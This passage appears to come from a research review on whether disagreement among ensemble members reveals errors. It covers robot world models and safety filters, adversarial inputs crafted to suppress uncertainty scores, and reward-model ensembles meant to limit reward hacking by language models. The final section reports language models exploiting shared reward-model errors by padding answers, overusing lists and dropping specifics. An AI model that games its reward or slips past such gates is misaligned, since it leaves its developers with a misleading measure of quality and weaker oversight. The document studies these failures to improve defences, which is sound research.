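On the slippery floor, removing the motion raised the members' prediction error by only 2% to 3%, even though the block had moved a median of 46 pixels across the three frames. For the original DINO-WM model, which its developers had trained much longer, the error fell by 2.5%. Using frames from a different rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The older frames therefore affect the predictions, but almost entirely through what they show rather than how the block moved between them.

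The predictor could fit the training data well with little use of the block's motion. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action are nearly enough to predict the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training episode.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that disagreement can signal a change only if the model can identify the change from the inputs it uses. The model can't identify the sudden shove at first because no input contains it. It can't identify the slippery floor because the predictor doesn't use the motion that would reveal it. Even when the model can identify a change, disagreement may not signal it, since the members could all respond to the evidence in the same wrong way.

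For this reason, they doubt that a more varied ensemble would solve the problem. Different encoders or randomised priors (fixed random functions added to each member) would change how the members extrapolate, but the members would still need to use the block's motion. They suggest predictors that estimate the current physics from recent history, as some legged robots already do from about half a second of movement. Training on several levels of friction would probably fix this case, but not a change in another property that was constant in training, such as the block's weight.

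Their explanation covers why disagreement didn't rise on the slippery floor, but it explains less well why disagreement fell. The block may have slid out of the pusher's reach, leaving fewer hard-to-predict contacts. The lighting result is easier to explain because new lighting changes the images directly, which is a covariate shift, whereas a slippery floor is closer to a concept shift.

The study covers only one task and one world model, and its three ensemble members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model. Better-trained members would disagree by different amounts, so the 2% and 5% alarm rates could change. The probe was also imprecise, with a median error of 4.8 pixels compared with a typical prediction error of 7.9 pixels.

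These problems are unlikely to have produced the main result. Each comparison used an otherwise identical rollout, and correcting for the probe's error raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. Every pair of ensemble members gave similar results, as did the largest-distance measure from MOReL. The insensitivity to motion also appeared in the fully trained model. Khan and Šiljak don't claim that MOPO or MOReL fail, since those methods use low-dimensional states and different models.

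### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Disagreement can also miss errors in imagined rollouts when the physics hasn't changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent world model in Dreamer, a widely used method for learning control from images. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks, with a five-member ensemble to measure disagreement. They then used the model to generate imagined rollouts of 50 steps, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the body positions.

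Errors accumulated whether the rollout began in a familiar or an unfamiliar state. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the predicted body moved further from its true position. The researchers attribute this to an "attractor" effect, in which the model's predictions drift back towards latent states that were common in training, where the members agree. When a comparison ensemble predicted low-dimensional states directly, its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and disagreement rose along with the error.

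The drift also made the model consistently predict more reward in imagined rollouts than the simulator gave for the same actions. Its reward predictions were accurate when real observations kept correcting the latent state. A trained controller does well much of the time, so the familiar states are often high-reward. A disagreement penalty would offer little protection here, because it would shrink while the overestimate remained.

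Part of the fall in disagreement may come from the design of the experiment. Berger and colleagues chose the states with the highest disagreement as the unfamiliar ones, so later states would tend to score lower anyway. But they chose familiar states for their low disagreement, so the same effect should have raised disagreement there. Instead, it stayed low while the error grew, which is harder to dismiss as a result of the design. The evidence for the attractor is weaker because it comes from plots that compress the latent states to two dimensions, and the researchers describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

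The harm from this depends on how the gate uses the score. A penalty summed over all steps grows little once the rollout returns to familiar states. MOReL halts a rollout the first time disagreement crosses the threshold, and UNISafe rates a rollout by its most dangerous step, so a high score at the start still counts in both. Neither rule would help with the rollouts that began in familiar states, because disagreement never rose in them.

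Khan and Šiljak didn't find an attractor in DINO-WM. Disagreement kept rising at a roughly constant rate over 50 imagined steps. It rose in good and bad rollouts alike, so the rise isn't a good guide to the error. Across all steps, the step number was as good as disagreement for ranking the physical error. A threshold on disagreement would therefore mostly limit the length of the rollout. The models may explain the different results, since DINO-WM uses frozen image features and Dreamer's encoder learns together with its dynamics. Berger and colleagues suspect that the attractor comes from the way such latent models learn, but nobody has tested this directly.

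### The effect of unfamiliar actions

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested models more like DINO-WM, with five predictors that shared one frozen image encoder. The task was to make a simulated cheetah run. When the actions came from a controller trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted image features. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

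The physics was the same in both cases and the actions were part of the model's input, so this weakness is separate from the one on the slippery floor. The members had the information to treat random actions as unfamiliar, but their disagreement didn't show which predictions were worst. Khan and Šiljak saw something similar with unfamiliar action sequences. By step 10, the physical error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, while disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

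Random actions are an extreme test, since a robot would rarely take them. But a planner evaluates many action sequences that no trained controller would produce, and it needs reliable scores for those too.

Vakalis also found that disagreement tracked prediction error better in two other families of world model, with rank correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for the frozen-encoder models, but the same formula made it slightly worse for the other two families. Disagreement alone was the safer default, although how well it worked differed considerably between models.

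Vakalis found that predictions moved closer to the training data than the real outcomes were, but the full attractor pattern specified in advance did not appear. So the evidence for an attractor is fairly good in Dreamer, partial in these models and absent in DINO-WM.

The correlation of 0.678 may also overstate how useful disagreement is to a robot, because it concerns errors in image features. In another of the models, Vakalis found that the predicted effect of an action on the features as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that encoded the cheetah's speed was almost unrelated to the true effect and about twice as large. A feature error can therefore look small even when the prediction is wrong about what matters for the task. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement ranked errors in latent states much better than errors in the block's position.

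### Comparing predictions with what happens

Once the robot has acted, it can compare the state it predicted with the one it observes. Unlike disagreement, this prediction error depends on what actually happened. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, it doubled on the slippery floor. At a threshold that flagged 5% of rollouts when nothing had changed, prediction error flagged 85% after the 80-pixel shove, while disagreement flagged 6%.

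Cao and Bansal built a safety filter on this idea. After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It uses the recent distances to set a radius around its next prediction, and searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value. If even that state is safe enough, the proposed action goes ahead. Larger prediction errors widen the radius, which makes the filter less likely to allow an action.

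The filter starts with the largest radius it allows, because it has no past errors to go on. After that, it sets the radius at a percentile of the errors so far. In the experiments, the target was for 20% of errors to exceed the radius, so this percentile starts at about the 80th. It rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point each time an error stays within it. The radius therefore widens quickly when several errors exceed it in a row, and shrinks slowly afterwards.

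The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit with the other filters. In another test, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin using a dustpan. The researchers replayed recorded throws under three conditions, with 480 runs in total. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued at least twice as many failed throws as any other filter. Each delayed image still looked normal, so the members of UNISafe's ensemble mostly agreed.

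However, UNISafe rescued many of the throws when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. In a simulated task with altered timing and delayed images, it had the fewest failures of all the filters, but only by intervening so often that the robot frequently stalled and left the task unfinished. Disagreement can thus be too low in a simple task and too high in a complicated one, which makes it hard to predict how a gate will behave in a new setting.

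Comparing predictions with reality warns a robot only after it has taken the step, and no improvement in the filter can change that. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and receives 15 images per second travels about 7 centimetres between images. The warning may still come soon enough to avoid an obstacle further along a slippery floor, but it comes too late if the first slip sends the robot down the stairs. The comparison also can't help a planner choose between imagined rollouts, because there are no observations yet to compare them with.

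Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees, but they prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the simulated arm, in at least 95% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47%. The proof assumes that conditions are like those in the calibration runs, which a changed floor would violate. The radius also has a maximum based on those runs, so after a very large change the filter can't become any more cautious.

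A large gap doesn't always mean danger. In the tomato test, the prediction error jumped when the arm picked up the dustpan and the tomato bounced around in it. The filter could also miss some changes, because it compares latent states and an encoder may leave out details that matter physically.

A robot could use both disagreement and prediction error, since they fail in different ways. Before the robot acts, disagreement can help it avoid plans that rely on unfamiliar states or movements, at least in the kinds of model where it has worked. The gap between prediction and observation can then show that the physics has changed, but the robot has to move before it can measure that gap. On an unknown floor, it would therefore have to start with movements small enough that a slip does no harm.

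## Does disagreement expose inputs crafted to deceive the model?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model go wrong, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. One might expect ensemble members to disagree on such an input, because an alteration that exploits one network's weights may not work on a network with different weights. Small alterations also tend to leave an input close to the boundary between two answers, where slight differences between members matter most.

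Early results suggested that disagreement could expose deceptive inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 defence that flagged images on which a network's predictions varied a lot under dropout. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Later that year, other researchers designed an attack that changed the network's answer while keeping this variance low. It got past the defence 98% of the time, but needed noticeably larger alterations to the images.

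The defence had worked only against attackers who ignored the uncertainty score. An attacker who takes the score into account can look for an image that the networks agree on but get wrong. There is plenty of freedom to find one, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while five networks with ten possible answers return only 50 probabilities.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rises sharply under three standard attacks, and recommends it for flagging suspicious inputs. But it tests only the easier case, attacks that aim just to change the answer. Even these attacks don't reliably raise uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty rose as an attack flipped the answer, then fell as the attack continued and the predictions settled on the same wrong answer.

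### Which gates each effect gets past

An attack can change the answer, lower the uncertainty or spoil the ranking of errors, and one effect doesn't imply the others.

| Effect of the attack | Consequence for a gate |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer, uncertainty still high | The gate can still defer, veto or raise an alarm |
| Lower uncertainty | An error or unfamiliar input can pass a fixed threshold |
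| Spoiled ranking | Reviewers with limited time check the wrong cases |

If an attacker halves the disagreement on every input, more errors fall below a fixed review threshold, but a team that always reviews the 5% of cases with the most disagreement still sees the same cases. If the attacker instead raises disagreement on right answers and lowers it on wrong ones, the team wastes its review time on right answers. The attacker can do this without changing any answers, so monitoring the system's accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

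An attacker can also cause harm by raising uncertainty everywhere, which sends radiologists many needless referrals or repeatedly stops a robot. If a planner penalizes disagreement, lowering the disagreement on one bad plan is enough to make the planner prefer it. Training a policy with such a penalty can similarly push it toward bad actions with low disagreement, even without an attacker.

### Making the members agree

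Ledda and colleagues studied attacks that lower a model's uncertainty whether or not its answer is right. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, including dropout and five-member deep ensembles, and let the attack change each colour value by up to 3% of its range. The ensemble and a network trained with dropout started with similar variance, but under attack it fell to around 0.0001 for dropout and 0.000001 for the ensemble. They concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested.

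A likely reason is that an ensemble's members are fixed, so the attacker can tailor the alteration to those networks, whereas dropout varies the network from run to run. But the difference may matter little in practice, because even a variance of 0.0001 means a spread of only about one percentage point, which many gates would treat as agreement.

Another of their tests is closer to what a gate does. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, which the networks hadn't trained on, and altered only the unfamiliar ones. Every method was reasonably good at rejecting unfamiliar images first when they were unaltered, but with large enough alterations, the methods, including the ensemble, began rejecting familiar images first.

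Most other studies of these attacks measure confidence or entropy instead of disagreement. Their results are relevant because disagreement cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If an attack pushes the average probability of "yes" to 0.99, that entropy is 0.08 bits, so disagreement is at most 0.08 bits. An attacker can therefore force the members to agree without knowing that the gate measures disagreement.

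### Spoiling the ranking without changing an answer

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that made networks less confident in their right answers and more confident in their wrong ones, without changing any answers. One target, the image classifier EfficientNet, was right on 77.7% of ImageNet images before and after the attack. No colour value in the images changed by more than 0.5% of its range. Yet after the attack, almost all of EfficientNet's answers were wrong on the 20% of images where it was most confident.

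The area under the risk-coverage curve, or average error rate among accepted images, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. If a model's overall error rate is e, the worst possible ranking puts every error first and gives an area of about

e (1 + ln(1/e)),

which is 55.8% for this classifier. The attack thus came very close to reversing the ranking completely.

Ensembles resisted attacks better than single networks, but mainly when the alterations were tiny. The table gives the same average error rate for a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, when the attacker had full access to the model. The ensembles' score was the confidence of their averaged prediction.

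| Model | No attack | Changes up to 0.05% | Changes up to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of five | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of ten | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

This is consistent with the finding that ensembles were the least robust method, since Ledda and colleagues compared them with dropout and a distance-based method, not with a single network's confidence.

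Galil and El-Yaniv tested the variance of a network's outputs under dropout, rather than disagreement between ensemble members. Ranking inputs by this variance gave an average error rate of about 12% before any attack. Attacking the variance itself raised the error rate to 45%, and attacking the network's ordinary confidence raised it to 62%, so keeping the choice of score secret would have given no protection here.

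Calibration can fail in the same way. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that raised an ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points without changing any of its answers. An operator who used the stated probabilities to estimate the number of errors would be badly misled.

### What an attacker needs

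These attacks are hardest when the attacker has no access to the members. Galil and El-Yaniv also used substitute networks to attack their five-member ensemble, which the attacker could query but not inspect. The changes were again at most 0.5% of the range.

| What the attacker used | Average error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|
| No attack | 6.4% |
| Substitutes with different designs | 18.2% |
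| Substitutes with the same design | 27.9% |
| The ensemble itself | 52.3% |

Secrecy therefore reduced the damage considerably, but even poorly matched substitutes nearly tripled the error rate. An ensemble built from a popular public design would protect less than its owner might hope.

To reverse the ranking, the attacker also needs to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply this information. Some attackers wouldn't need it. A loan applicant, for example, could try to make the lender's model more confident in approving the loan.

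The results for the smallest alterations apply mainly to attackers who can reach the numbers inside the system. Ordinary image files store each colour in 256 steps, so a change of 0.05% of the range is about an eighth of a step and would disappear when the attacker saved the file. A change of 0.5% is slightly more than one step, which a file can store.

The main tests on deep ensembles date from 2021 to 2023. There are few newer ones, but the older tests remain relevant because deep ensembles are still the standard method, according to the 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) mostly attacked Bayesian models, which average over many plausible settings of their weights. One model, a network trained on handwritten digits, normally gave higher entropy on letters than on digits. Small alterations to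 the inputs nearly erased this difference. Raising the entropy on digits was easier than lowering it on letters, so causing false alarms may be easier than avoiding detection.

Arce and colleagues got mixed results when the attacker had only partial knowledge. In predicting wine quality, an attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. But in a simple regression where the attacker had different data and different prior assumptions, no attempt to raise the uncertainty succeeded, whatever the size of the alteration. How much secrecy helps seems to depend heavily on the model and the attacker's goal.

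### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already suggested adding it to deep ensembles. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) compared plain and adversarially trained ensembles on unfamiliar images altered to look familiar. Ensembles trained on digits were tested on letters, and ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs of house numbers. The gate rejected any image on which the ensemble's confidence was below 90%. Ideally it would have rejected every image, since all of them were unfamiliar.

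| Ensemble | Letters rejected: before attack | After | House numbers rejected: before attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 26% | 53% | 39% or 43% |
| Trained on smaller alterations | 60% | 44% | 93% | 65% |
| Trained on larger alterations | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |

(The paper gives two different figures for the plain ensemble on altered house numbers.)

Adversarial training clearly helped, but largely by making the ensembles reject more images even before the attack. On letters, the attack cut the rejection rate by 18 percentage points for the plain ensemble and by 13 to 16 points for the others. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many familiar images the adversarially trained ensembles rejected, so it is unclear how much this protection reduced their usefulness. They also used a weaker version of their attack on ensembles than on other methods, so a determined attacker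 could probably lower the rejection rates further. When they allowed alterations four times as large, the two adversarially trained ensembles rejected only 42% and 70% of the house numbers.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, explain why adversarial training makes models cautious. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β in either direction. In their idealised analysis, the output that minimises the training loss is

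z − β(2z − 1).

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the model should output 0.82. This makes it underconfident on ordinary inputs, but an attacker must shift its output further to make it overconfident.

They tested 23 adversarially trained models, using the entropy of single networks as the score. For six of them, they measured how well entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. In five models, an attack on the unfamiliar images reduced AUROC from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. In the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Yet that model was the best of the six at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.91 even under attack. Good results on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore don't guarantee protection on another.

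The benefit also depends on the size of the alterations. Galil and El-Yaniv found that an adversarially trained EfficientNet had about half the average error rate of the ordinary version when alterations were at most 0.05% of the range (14.5% against 29.2%), but did no better when they could reach 0.5%. They suggest that training had focused on larger alterations that change the answer, and that including attacks on confidence might work better. In the calibration test by Emde and colleagues, an adversarially trained classifier's error rose only from 9.0 to 13.5 points under the most damaging attack of the same size, though it started out worse calibrated than the ordinary classifier.

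Some systems return a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training makes these sets larger even for unaltered inputs, which leaves more answers for a person to sort through.

### Guarantees against small alterations

Testing against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Certification tries to prove a limit on what any alteration up to a given size can do. Emde and colleagues used a method that runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. The method gives a size below which alterations provably can't change the answer, and it also gives limits on the confidence. From these, they estimated the worst calibration error an attacker could cause.

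The estimates grow quickly with the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. For the best CIFAR-10 models, the worst-case calibration error was 10 points at a size of 0.05, 27 points at 0.2 and 47 points at 1. The share of images with a provably correct answer fell from about 85% to below 40%. Changing every colour value by the 3% that Ledda and colleagues allowed in 2023 would give a size of about 1.7, which is beyond this range. The calibration figures are approximate, because the search for the worst case may miss it.

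*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs less computation and works on existing models without retraining. It groups predictions by confidence and calculates a limit on each group's calibration error when the images are slightly altered. Across eight medical image tasks with familiar data, the limits held in 90% to 99% of groups, depending on the network and the attack. On three tasks where the test data had shifted, they held in as few as 23% of groups for one network. The method estimates how quickly confidence changes near each image instead of proving a limit on it, and Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step.

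Both methods concern a single model's confidence. A gate based on disagreement would need a limit on how far an alteration can lower disagreement. If the limit were 0.1 bits and the threshold 0.2 bits, the gate would still catch any altered input whose disagreement was above 0.3 bits before the alteration.

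## Does an ensemble of reward models stop an optimiser from exploiting their errors?

Training can find answers that fool a model even when nobody intends to fool it. Developers of language models often train them to please a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit the network so that the predicted probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

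1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer.

Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, happens when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. For example, if people slightly preferred longer answers in the recorded pairs, the reward model may score answers higher just for being longer, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to pad its answers.

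Developers commonly optimise against a score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually subtract a penalty for how far the model has moved from its starting version, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty limits hacking but also holds back real improvements.

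Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, just as a planner favours imagined rollouts with overestimated rewards. An ensemble should help if its reward models overrate different answers.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

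- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, so that an answer is only as good as its harshest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

The table applies them to three answers, with λ = 0.5. One answer is good. Another is bad, but one reward model overrates it. The third is also bad, but it is padded, and all three reward models overrate length.

| Answer | True value | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
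|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Overrated by one model | 0 | 3.6, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.24 |
| Padded | 0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the answer that a single model overrates above the good answer, while the minimum and the penalty rank the good answer higher. But all three rules rank the padded answer above the good one. Raising λ widens the padded answer's lead under the penalty, because its scores are closer together than the good answer's.

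Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula,

−β log(average of exp(−score/β)).

This gives the mean when β is very large and approaches the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the penalty rule assumes a bell curve. The scores for the answer that one model overrates are far from a bell curve, so the penalty gives that answer −0.24, which is lower than any member's score.

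The formula always gives a value between the minimum and the mean. The padded answer therefore scores between 1.9 and 2.0 and the good answer between 0.8 and 1.0, so the padded answer scores higher however pessimistic the formula is made.

Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, so the penalty on any one answer is very noisy. The members also need a common zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that preference data fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If one member scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, taking the minimum always selects that member's score, and the others have no influence. They solved this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

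### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of such ensembles for language models. Collecting human opinions on every answer would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. All five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

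In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

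The researchers also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when they optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when they penalised the variance. The penalty kept the language model close to answers on which the members agreed, and in this experiment the gold model also scored those answers higher. But the noise came from randomly flipped labels, which don't favour any feature of an answer, such as its length. Human raters may favour such features, so the experiment left out one of the most likely causes of shared error.

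Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on preference data for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to their source.

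The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out human preferences. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to which answers a reward model will favour in a search.

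The choice of seed also mattered for ensembles. A larger reward model scored the chosen Reddit summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Members that share their pretraining have less chance to develop different errors, which fits the later finding by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that shared training reduces disagreement. Over-optimisation under reinforcement learning was also rarest when members differed in pretraining.

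Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found little difference between the aggregation rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. However, cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for hacks that had survived in ensembles with different pretraining, using the mean of the scores. They found five:

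- About half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length.
- The amount of text that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained to be faithful became much shorter.
- These summaries also left out more of the numbers in the source.

In each case, every member rewarded the change, so the ensemble did too. The last two hacks are easy to understand, since a summary with few specific claims has few chances to be wrong. The researchers suggest that training moved the answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

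### What a larger ensemble converges to

These results raise the question of whether enough members would eventually remove the problem. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, answer it for the mean rule. They study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight κ, and assume that training finds the best possible language model for that objective. The probability of each answer is then proportional to

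its starting probability × exp(score/κ).

If the reward models are independent draws from one training procedure and their scores are bounded, the true quality that the language model reaches converges, as the number of members n grows, to what it would reach with the procedure's average reward model. The rate of convergence is 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if that average equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, it converges to the language model that suits the biased reward.

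For example, suppose a language model starts out equally likely to write the good answer, worth 1, and the padded one, worth 0, so the average true value is 0.5. Suppose also that the procedure's average scores are 1 for the good answer and 2 for the padded one.

| KL weight κ | Average true value with a perfect reward model | With unlimited biased members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

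A weaker KL penalty amplifies the effects of training, whether good or bad. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the distortion depends on exp(error/κ), where κ is the KL weight, so it grows exponentially as the error increases or κ shrinks.

If all the reward models start from the same pretrained network, they share its errors, and averaging cannot remove them. Pretraining with different seeds makes some of these errors differ between models and lets averaging cancel them out, which may be why varying the seed helped in the 2023 experiments.

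The theorem doesn't specify how many members would be enough. Its error bound includes a constant that, in the worst case, is exp(2B/κ)/κ, where B is the largest possible score. With B = 2 and κ = 0.25, the worst-case value is about 35 million, though the real constant could be far smaller. The researchers tested other parts of their theory but ran no experiments with ensembles.

### The error that scores cannot reveal

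*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), separates the error that averaging removes from the error that an optimiser can still exploit. In their model, each evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose J evaluators have errors with variance σ² across possible answers to a prompt, and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. If any constant offset for the prompt is the same for all evaluators, then

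error variance of the mean = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two always add up to σ². The table gives values for five evaluators with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Among ensembles of equally accurate evaluators, the one whose members disagree least has the least reliable mean, because its members' errors are the most correlated. Adding evaluators cannot lower the mean's error variance below ρσ², the part due to errors they share, where σ² is each evaluator's error variance and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

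Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can measure this common part from the scores alone. Scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 could come from three models that overrate a worthless padded answer by about two points, or from three accurate models judging an answer that is worth 2. No aggregation rule can distinguish these two cases.

They then limit the damage that a search can do. If a system picks the best of K answers by the mean score, the score will overstate the chosen answer's quality, on average, by no more than

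√(2v ln K),

apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v is the error variance of the mean, and the errors must have no heavier tails than a bell curve. With 16 answers, the limit is 1.05 points if the five evaluators' errors are independent and 2.26 if their correlation is 0.9. With 256 answers, these limits rise to 1.49 and 3.19. So a much larger search does only moderately more harm under these assumptions, but a reward model that occasionally overrates a strange answer enormously would violate them. The result also doesn't generally cover reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps changing in response to the scores.

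Simulations with bell-curve errors stayed within the limits in all 120 settings, as expected. In a more informative test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five real evaluators chose among them. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. Choosing by mean score gave a right answer for 12 of those 44, while choosing by minimum score or with a variance penalty gave 13 each. The single evaluator that had done best on separate problems picked a right answer for 9. Averaged over all possible choices of evaluator, five evaluators did slightly better than one (by 2.8 percentage points) and overstated quality less.

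This matches Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that averaging helps and the choice of rule matters little. However, the language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt. With so few correct answers, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) offers another hint that much of the benefit comes from averaging rather than from the disagreement score. Fu and Xue trained a reward model with several specialised parts, then merged the parts into one ordinary network, which left no members to disagree. When they used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters, most versions of the merged reward model generally led to better answers than four-member ensembles did under any of the three rules. Hacking still occurred, and the larger reward model that judged the answers had learned from the same preference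 data, so the test couldn't detect errors it shared with the reward models being tested.

Finding the error that the evaluators share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as checked answers or human ratings. This is difficult if the evidence is noisy, because a mistake in it looks like a mistake that all the evaluators made. Afrin and Shihab show that two sources of outside evidence with independent errors solve this problem in principle. But when they calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

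### Training the errors away

Disagreement can also guide a search for errors before training starts. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. They paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks.

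The search exposed weaknesses in leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacks had worked in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. In reinforcement learning on real preference data, training with the retrained reward model could run for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean or with the mean minus a penalty for spread. The whole process took about three times as much computing as the standard process.

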